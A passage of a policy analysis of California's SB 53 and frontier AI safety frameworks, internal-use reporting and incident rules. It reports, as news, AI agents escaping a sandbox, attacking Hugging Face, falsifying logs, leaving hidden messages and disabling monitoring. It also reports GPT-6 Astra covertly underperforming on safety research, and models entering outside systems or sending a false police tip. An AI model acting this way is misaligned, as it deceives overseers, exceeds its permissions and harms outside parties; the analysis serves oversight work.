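The gap is largest in governance, where companies need the least new science. For example, a company can name the person who can stop a release without having a better test for dangerous capabilities. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

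Much of the wording was also hard to enforce. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without saying how severity would be measured. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let one company's lower standards justify another's. Companies typically addressed the danger of losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

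These scores rate companies' documents, not their behaviour, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The benchmark also comes largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and a company could reasonably dispute parts of it. The 54 percent figure is harder for companies to dismiss, because it covers only commitments that at least one of them had already made. It shows that companies could write more detailed frameworks, but not that the extra commitments would prevent accidents.

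SB 53 addresses only some of these weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and the law now requires a published reason for any material change. It also includes internal governance among the topics a framework must cover. But it does not require a company to state how much risk it will accept, look for dangers not already listed, or say when it would pause, so a company could comply fully and still score poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly scored the law itself against ten principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

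### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic check on whether companies follow their frameworks. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, outsiders had made a public allegation against one of the largest developers.

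The company was OpenAI, whose framework is called the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

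OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

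Critics disputed both the interpretation and the finding about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. The Midas Project also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

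The reasoning behind OpenAI's interpretation is sensible, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to cause trouble unsupervised. The timing is harder to defend, because when a company explains a safety rule only as it releases the model in question, people may suspect that it chose the explanation to fit the release.

The legal outcome would depend on how a court read the framework. If the text clearly required the safeguards, OpenAI broke its duty to follow it, and good faith would be no defence to that charge. If the text was ambiguous, the court would have to decide which side's reading to favor. In contract cases, courts sometimes interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, and companies facing penalties can usually demand fair notice of the rules, but a company that wrote the rules itself has a weak claim that it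 lacked notice. If OpenAI's explanation amounted to a change in the framework, the company would also have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not the allegation is correct, the Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific risk rating. If OpenAI had promised safeguards "as appropriate", the allegation would have had much less basis.

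### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure environments.

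These allegations resemble the breaches that SB 53 punishes, but the complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Those older laws let Bonta challenge misleading assurances about safety without first proving what a framework required, and seek more than SB 53's penalties. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

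OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made extensive efforts to understand and address it since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of this. If Bonta wins, vague frameworks will protect companies less, because the state will be able to hold them to reassuring statements they make elsewhere. Companies might then keep their promises or make fewer of them.

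### Whether the state should set a minimum level of detail

State guidance could reduce the legal advantage of writing a vague framework. The state might specify that an adequate description of testing must name the test, the result that triggers action and the person who decides. Each company would still choose its own test and threshold, but outsiders could check whether it had done what it promised and compare it with its competitors.

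It is unclear who could issue such guidance, because Cal OES's express power to write regulations does not cover frameworks. The Attorney General could publish an opinion on how much detail "describes how" requires. Courts would not have to accept it, but companies would learn from it when to expect a lawsuit, and that would probably lead some of them to write more.

Companies could also treat the minimum as a maximum and delete anything the guidance does not require. This is a real danger for the few frameworks that already go further. It matters less for most, which have little to delete, since the median score is 18 percent.

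The main argument for letting companies choose their own tests and safeguards is that nobody yet knows which ones work best. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. If the state had required a particular bioweapons test in 2025, companies might now be spending money on a test that is uninformative because every new model gets the same result.

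This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a much weaker reason to let a company leave the test it uses now out of its framework. If the company finds a better test, it can change the framework and need only publish the new version with an explanation.

Stricter rules might also protect the leading companies from competition. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its rivals. Requiring more detailed frameworks would hinder them only slightly, because only large frontier developers have to write one, and a few extra pages cost them very little. The concern is stronger for expensive requirements such as outside audits, especially if lawmakers extended them to smaller companies.

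### Europe's more prescriptive code

The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

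The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must define measurable levels of risk, based on what its model can do, and explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

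The vague clause about biological weapons would probably not satisfy the code, because it contains nothing measurable. The specific clause would come closer, but the company would also have to explain why blocking 99 percent of the requests is enough. The code still lets the company propose the number. The code's main advantage over SB 53 is that the company must defend its choice to a regulator.

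California's approach has an advantage for the public, however. SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself, with any redactions, while the European code requires only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore send the AI Office a detailed framework and publish a less detailed one in California. It would have a legal reason to, since California can penalise it for breaking the published version.

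In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have spared companies from following two sets of rules, but California would have had to rely on other governments for enforcement. The enacted law lets companies substitute only federal rules, and only for incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills and international approaches up to June 2026, finds that governments are moving towards similar broad outlines but still disagree about key definitions and scope.

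California may now move closer to the European approach. CalMatters reports that the baseline standards state agencies recommended in November would refer to national and international standards. According to UA.News, licensed outside auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state might require that a model give a novice no substantial help with biological weapons, and an auditor would then choose the test requests and the pass mark. A company would gain much less from a vague framework under this system, because the state could enforce the standard directly.

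## Reports on models used inside the companies

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model, and by then its own staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The law relies on the confidential internal-use summary to cover such periods.

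### How a model can do harm before release

A company's newest internal model is usually more capable than the models it sells, and often has access that no customer's copy would have. The company may use it to work on the code that trains the next model, on safety tests or on security controls. Some employees use versions without the usual safety filters. Customers and outside researchers might notice problems in a released model, but they usually cannot examine an internal one.

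In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues consider two sources of danger. A model might misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee might misuse or steal it, perhaps for a foreign government. Either could lead to a large-scale attack or leave a copy of the model outside the company's control. A less familiar danger is sabotage of the company's own research. A model that helps write training data for its successor could corrupt that data, and the damage might build up over several generations before anyone noticed.

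Internal models have already harmed outsiders, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### What companies must send, and what the state does with it

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Because of the word "any", a developer that makes no assessment arguably has nothing to summarise, so it could avoid reporting risks to the state by not assessing them.

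The rules on frameworks partly close this gap, because a company must keep the promises it makes in its framework about internal use. A company that promises an assessment before each new model goes into wide internal use must carry it out and summarise it, but one that promises to assess internal use "where appropriate" may have to report very little to the state.

An earlier version of the bill required companies to include internal models in the risk assessments they disclosed publicly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, one of several changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

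The act sets no length, topics or standard of evidence for the summary. Cal OES quotes the duty on its page about the law but offers no template. The company can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the agency in writing, without the agency's approval. A yearly schedule looks hard to defend when models change every few months, but the state would probably have to go to court to challenge it.

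The act requires even less of the state. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the text in AGORA contains no such duty for internal-use summaries. The agency's express power to forward documents to other officials doesn't cover the summaries, and neither does the annual public report. The act does require Cal OES to restrict access to the summaries to people with "a specific need to know".

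Officials will presumably read the summaries they receive, but they would have no clear instructions about what to do if one contained something alarming. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing, inadequate or misleading summary, but might never see the summaries. A state lawyer investigating a company probably has a specific need to know, though the act is unclear even on that.

### What the summaries could cover

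Two papers from the spring of 2026 propose the missing content, and both go well beyond what SB 53 requires. One is the guide by Delaney and colleagues. The other is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley.

Delaney and colleagues want each company to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. They borrow the detective's trio of means, motive and opportunity:

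- Means: could the model do serious harm and hide it? Evidence includes the share of the company's real coding tasks that it can complete, and whether it can conceal its reasoning.
- Motive: is it inclined to? Companies can run "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave, and keep records of cheating in ordinary work.
- Opportunity: would anyone stop it? This depends on the model's permissions, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitoring systems catch.

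The company would report on employees under the same headings, covering how much more an insider could do with the internal model than with a public one, how it vets staff, and how many people have access.

Delaney and colleagues expect companies to rely more and more on evidence about a model's motives, because claims that a model lacks the means to do harm weaken as models improve, and controls can fail in ways nobody foresaw. But motive is the hardest of the three to measure, because a model may behave well only in situations that look like tests.

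Their standard for "acceptably safe" is also debatable. A company would have to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. This focuses attention on what is new about the internal model, but the standard becomes weaker whenever any company releases dangerous AI. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that companies could excuse weak internal controls by pointing to competitors with weaker ones.

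Charnock and colleagues organise their questions under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would ask, for instance, how long models work without human steering, which uses the company forbids, and how much of its internal computing goes to these models. Recognising that companies may not answer everything, they pick four questions that offer a lot of information for little burden:

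1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The papers define internal use differently. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems that are riskier than anything the company has released because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards or were trained in a way that makes their behaviour harder to predict. Their definition could cover a dangerous model that falls below SB 53's computing threshold.

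The papers nearly agree on timing. Both recommend a report at least every three months and another when something important changes. Delaney and colleagues would require the extra report within 14 days of a change that undermines the existing safety case. If Mythos Preview's arrival in February counted as such a change, Anthropic would have had to report by about 10 March. On a purely quarterly schedule, the six weeks before the announcement could have fallen entirely between two summaries. But the company decides whether a change triggers a report, which weakens the requirement, and Charnock and colleagues add that frequent triggers could encourage rushed reports.

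### A thin summary and a useful one

Suppose a company has carried out an assessment and sends Cal OES this:

> During the quarter we assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models under our framework. We concluded that the risk remains low.

This is arguably a summary of an assessment, and an official who reads it learns almost nothing. A page of answers like these, with invented figures, would be much more useful:

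| Question | Answer in a useful summary |
|---|---|
| Which internal system is the riskiest? | An unreleased model, in use since 3 May. It completes 61 percent of our engineers' coding tasks, against 44 percent for our best public model. |
| What can it do alone? | It works for up to nine hours without human steering and can edit training code. |
| Who checks its work? | Human experts review 70 percent of its changes to training code. Another AI model reviews the rest. |
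| Would we notice sabotage? | In tests, our monitors caught 46 of 50 planted attempts. |
| What went wrong this quarter? | The model twice used a password that it had found but had no permission to use. We have since restricted its access. |
| Why might we be mistaken? | It often recognises our tests, so it may behave worse in real work. |

An official could ask why 30 percent of the changes to training code are checked only by an AI model, and whether the four missed attempts had anything in common. Next quarter's figures would show whether human review was shrinking. None of the answers reveals how the monitors work. The last row follows Delaney and colleagues' advice to include the best arguments against a report's own conclusion.

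### Cost and honesty

Charnock and colleagues did not measure what such reports would cost. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company must inventory its internal models. They expect little expense afterwards because large developers already produce test results and safety documents. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the work further by letting companies reuse recent tests and send short updates when little has changed. Setting up and running the tests could cost far more than reporting the results, but skipping tests to save money would be a more serious problem than the reporting burden.

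Charnock and colleagues also think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead", because companies must publish frameworks and regulators can compare later events with them. This seems too optimistic. A company seeking investors or trying to avoid stricter laws has good reason to make its internal use look safe, and it can do so by choosing what to include, without lying. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. Under SB 53, Cal OES cannot inspect the company and the public cannot see the summary.

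### How much research AI now does

Legislators wrote the internal-use rule in 2025 mostly to prepare for a future problem, which has arrived quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

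The agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. They completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI stresses that people remain central to its research. Still, of the three types of task, the agents do best at monitoring training runs, where a misbehaving model could hide a problem in its successor.

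There is also much more of this work to supervise. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by September the research division logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents had still done less work than humans.

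The evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), and the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that share very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work.

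Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's and Google's internal figures show AI handling much shorter research tasks than influential forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. That is a good reason to doubt that full automation is imminent. The summaries are just as necessary, though, because the disagreement is about what happens inside the laboratories, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

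If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. A quarterly summary would then cover roughly twice as much change as it would have when SB 53 became law. California would also find it very hard to use its proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement without regular figures on how much research is done by AI.

### Candour and public scrutiny

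The Legislature justified keeping these assessments secret by finding that disclosing them could threaten public safety. This is plainly right for some details, such as a list of what a company's monitors look for, which would help a dishonest employee and perhaps a misbehaving model that came across it. Both papers therefore propose giving the public a general summary and regulators the sensitive details. Delaney and colleagues would also put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex.

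Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version shared with METR, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the pace had more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

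This example shows how much a public summary can leave out, though a single case cannot prove that secrecy produced the franker version. The public learned of the difference only because METR had negotiated the right to publish its conclusions. A Cal OES official who noticed a similar gap between a company's press release and its confidential summary would have no express authority to tell the public.

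Even METR could not show readers most of its best evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by contrast, OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, even though they help competitors, because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. OpenAI also wants the law to require laboratories to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

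McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods but weak for most of the information the state needs. A competitor gains little from learning that human experts review 70 percent of a company's changes to training code. Disclosing that figure might embarrass the company, which is part of how public scrutiny works.

Some improvements would not require publishing the summaries. Cal OES could issue a template based on Charnock and colleagues' four questions, though companies would be free to ignore it. The need-to-know rule limits access to the reports, so it probably would not stop the agency from listing which companies had filed and when. The Legislature could go further by requiring officials to review each summary and by adding combined figures to the annual report on incidents.

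## Which incidents must be reported and how the state sorts them

Frameworks and internal-use summaries cover dangers that a company can foresee. A separate rule requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. The rule covers both released models and those in internal use. Its first serious test was OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, and a Cal OES official concluded that the law did not require a report.

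### Four kinds of incident

In AGORA's copy of the act, a critical safety incident is any of these:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

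The deception clause is the only one that can apply before harm occurs, since the clauses on weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require actual harm. People who describe the law tend to miss the deception clause. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the summer's attacks, mentions incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but not deception.

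Requiring harm gives some strange results. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service quietly copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, but it arguably would if a burglar broke a guard's wrist while stealing the same file, because the act sets no minimum for "bodily injury". A model that copied itself onto servers in three countries would not trigger the loss-of-control clause until it injured someone.

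The catastrophic-risk clause is unclear about how much harm it requires. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds, and the release killed three people, the Attorney General could argue that the risk materialised and the three deaths resulted from it. The developer could answer that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens. Arnold and Llerena (2026) seem to share the developer's view in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, since they treat the clause as requiring the full toll of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

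Other definitions of an incident differ from California's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared several and found no agreement on whether an event that could have caused harm, but didn't, is an incident. The EU's AI Act requires harm but accepts more kinds of it than California's law does, including serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model permanently wrecked a water plant's control system, did $200 million in damage and hurt nobody, the event would meet the European definition, but it would meet California's only if the model had also deceived its developer. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts even near misses.

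### When the deadline starts

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, and can amend the report as it learns more. The act does not define discovery. It could mean when an employee understands what happened, or later, when the company's lawyers decide that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

A developer can learn about an attack weeks before it learns that its models were deceptive. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The best public evidence of deception came in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Assuming the attack was a critical safety incident, the report was due by 5 August at the latest if "discovery" means knowing about the attack, but possibly not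 until September if it means knowing about the deception.

SB 53 lacks the phrase "knew or should have known", which lawmakers often use to penalise carelessness, so a company that monitors its models badly seems to get more time to report than one that monitors them well. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems only because it went back through about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement, and without that search it would have had nothing to report. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the search at a legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

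Legislators added the 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury by amendment in July 2025, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The rule covers little because, outside the deception clause, an event is not a critical safety incident until it has done harm. For example, a company might learn on Monday that a user has obtained its model's help with a nerve agent and plans to release the agent on Wednesday. The 24-hour rule does not seem to apply, because nobody has been hurt yet.

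An emergency rule should cover the clearest emergency, even though any responsible company would call the police anyway. Legislators could fix the omission by applying the deadline to any imminent danger from a frontier model.

The European deadlines depend on the type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to notify Cal OES whether the incident involves a death or a deceptive model, although the Governor's expert panel has proposed 48 hours.

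### Who can file a report and who can read it

Public access to the portal is useful because a victim may know about an attack before the developer does. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

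KQED contrasts the confidentiality of these reports with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to reveal what happened. Under SB 53, the state can know about a serious AI incident for months without the public knowing.

The act lets Cal OES share reports with state and federal bodies but does not list cities or private companies as recipients. If a developer reported that its model had found a way into a hospital's network, the agency could probably warn the hospital without handing over the report, but the act does not explicitly authorize this. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear authority to pass such information to vulnerable companies.

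Cal OES may let companies follow federal reporting standards, whether set by law, regulation or guidance, instead of the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standards but fails to meet them violates SB 53, so California could penalise it for not following federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary. However, the federal standards need not require companies to report to the state, so Cal OES could receive few reports.

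Developing a suitable scheme may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled how to define the incidents companies must report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the usual safety filters and ran the models as agents in an environment without open internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Between 9 and 13 July they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions, according to a Politico article quoted in the Assembly's background paper.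 Mission Local reports that around 700 agents took part.

Arnold and Llerena say that the financial harm was limited and nobody was physically injured. That rules out the three clauses that require harm and leaves the deception clause, which has several conditions.

For the incident to qualify, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they thought the agents might just have tried every available way to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation, by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and had falsified logs, which seems clearly deceptive.

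The purpose of the deception must also have been to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Logs are a basic monitoring tool, so falsifying them probably meets this condition, especially if the model also escaped from the test environment.

The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking skills on set problems, so KQED overstates the exception when it says that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably falls outside the exception.

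The hardest condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes greater harm possible, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury. But the agents did two of the things listed in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, though on a smaller scale than it requires: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. The clause also requires the incident to demonstrate a greater risk, not to cause a catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now work around technical controls. That would make it awkward for the company to argue that the attack revealed little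 about the danger.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this attack falls outside the deception clause. The evidence now public seems to make a stronger case for a mandatory report than Cal OES's position suggests, though a court could decide either way.

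KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. In KQED's account, the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI also filed a report in the state's portal.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the attack does not depend on the answer. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escaping agents. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the older laws he relies on, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, but the number of violations in the lawsuit could be large.

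The complaint also mentions what may be a better example for the deception clause. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Ordinary internal work is not an evaluation, so the exception would not apply. But the clause requires that a model actually use deceptive techniques, so if OpenAI found only that its agents could disable monitoring, that would not be an incident under the clause.

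### Claude's break-ins and the false police tip

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Guru had described three of these cases to legislators. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open. The organisations whose systems the models entered had names very similar to invented names used in the tests.

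SB 53 does not appear to require a report of these incidents. Nobody has described injuries or damage large enough to meet the clauses that require harm, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The company did conclude that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but ignoring such evidence does not amount to deceiving the developer. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, and the act encourages reports about such models but does not require them. Mission Local also says that SB 53 did not cover the incidents.

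Guru said Anthropic stopped the tests, notified the affected organisations and brought in an outside group to review what happened. Anthropic could also have reported voluntarily to Cal OES. Outsiders would learn of such a report only if the company or an official mentioned it. The same is true of the next two cases.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. The deception clause seems not to apply, because it covers only deception of the developer and the model misled the police. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, the loss-of-control clause might have applied, but only if Haiku 4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is doubtful, because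 it is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. SB 53 would not have sped this up, since it probably did not require a report, and even if it had, the deadline would have run only from discovery.

### Research that GPT-6 Astra did badly

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is a harder case. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as improving AI's capabilities. The model did not tell anyone it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to catch it doing so.

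By inventing an obstacle, the model used a deceptive technique against its developer. Whether it subverted OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" depends on the task. Secretly doing poor work on a new monitoring system might qualify, because the company would end up with weaker monitoring than it thought it had, but doing poor research on an unrelated question would not.

The exception for evaluations could cover the matched tasks, since OpenAI designed the comparison to measure this behaviour. It would not cover what staff saw in ordinary work. Whether that had to be reported depends on catastrophic risk, and the evidence there is mixed. A model that secretly weakens safety research could do great damage over several generations of AI. But the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that for many of the tasks an open refusal would arguably have been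 right. A developer could reasonably conclude that SB 53 did not require a report. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the model had sabotaged the monitors OpenAI relies on.

### Sorting the reports

Singer and colleagues name triage as one of California's main design choices. In a hospital, triage means deciding which patient a doctor sees first. For incident reports, it means separating those that need action within hours from those that need investigation and those that officials only have to record. One possible scheme would look like this:

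| What the report describes | What the state does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People or systems are still in danger, or don't know that they are | Calls the developer within hours, warns those at risk and brings in the police or federal agencies | The attack on Hugging Face while agents were still inside its systems |
| The danger has stopped, but the cause is unclear or the model deceived its developer | Asks for evidence over the following weeks and passes the findings to other agencies | The same attack after 21 July; GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance |
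| The cause is known, the developer has fixed it and little harm resulted | Records the facts in a standard form and looks for patterns | The false tip, once the Philadelphia police knew about it |

Urgent reports are not always the most important. The false tip needed a quick phone call because it could have misled a murder investigation, but California had little to investigate. GPT-6 Astra's poor research needed no immediate response, but it may reveal more about the long-term danger from AI.

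Officials can sort reports this way only if the form collects the right facts. The act requires it to cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The reasons are a legal argument, which is of little use to an official trying to work out whether an attack is still going on. A first notice should instead answer questions like these:

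- Is the activity continuing, and can the developer stop it?
- Who outside the company could suffer harm, and have they been told?
- Which model was involved, and could it reach the internet, passwords or physical equipment?
- Did it deceive anyone or tamper with logs?
- Who at the company can answer questions tonight?

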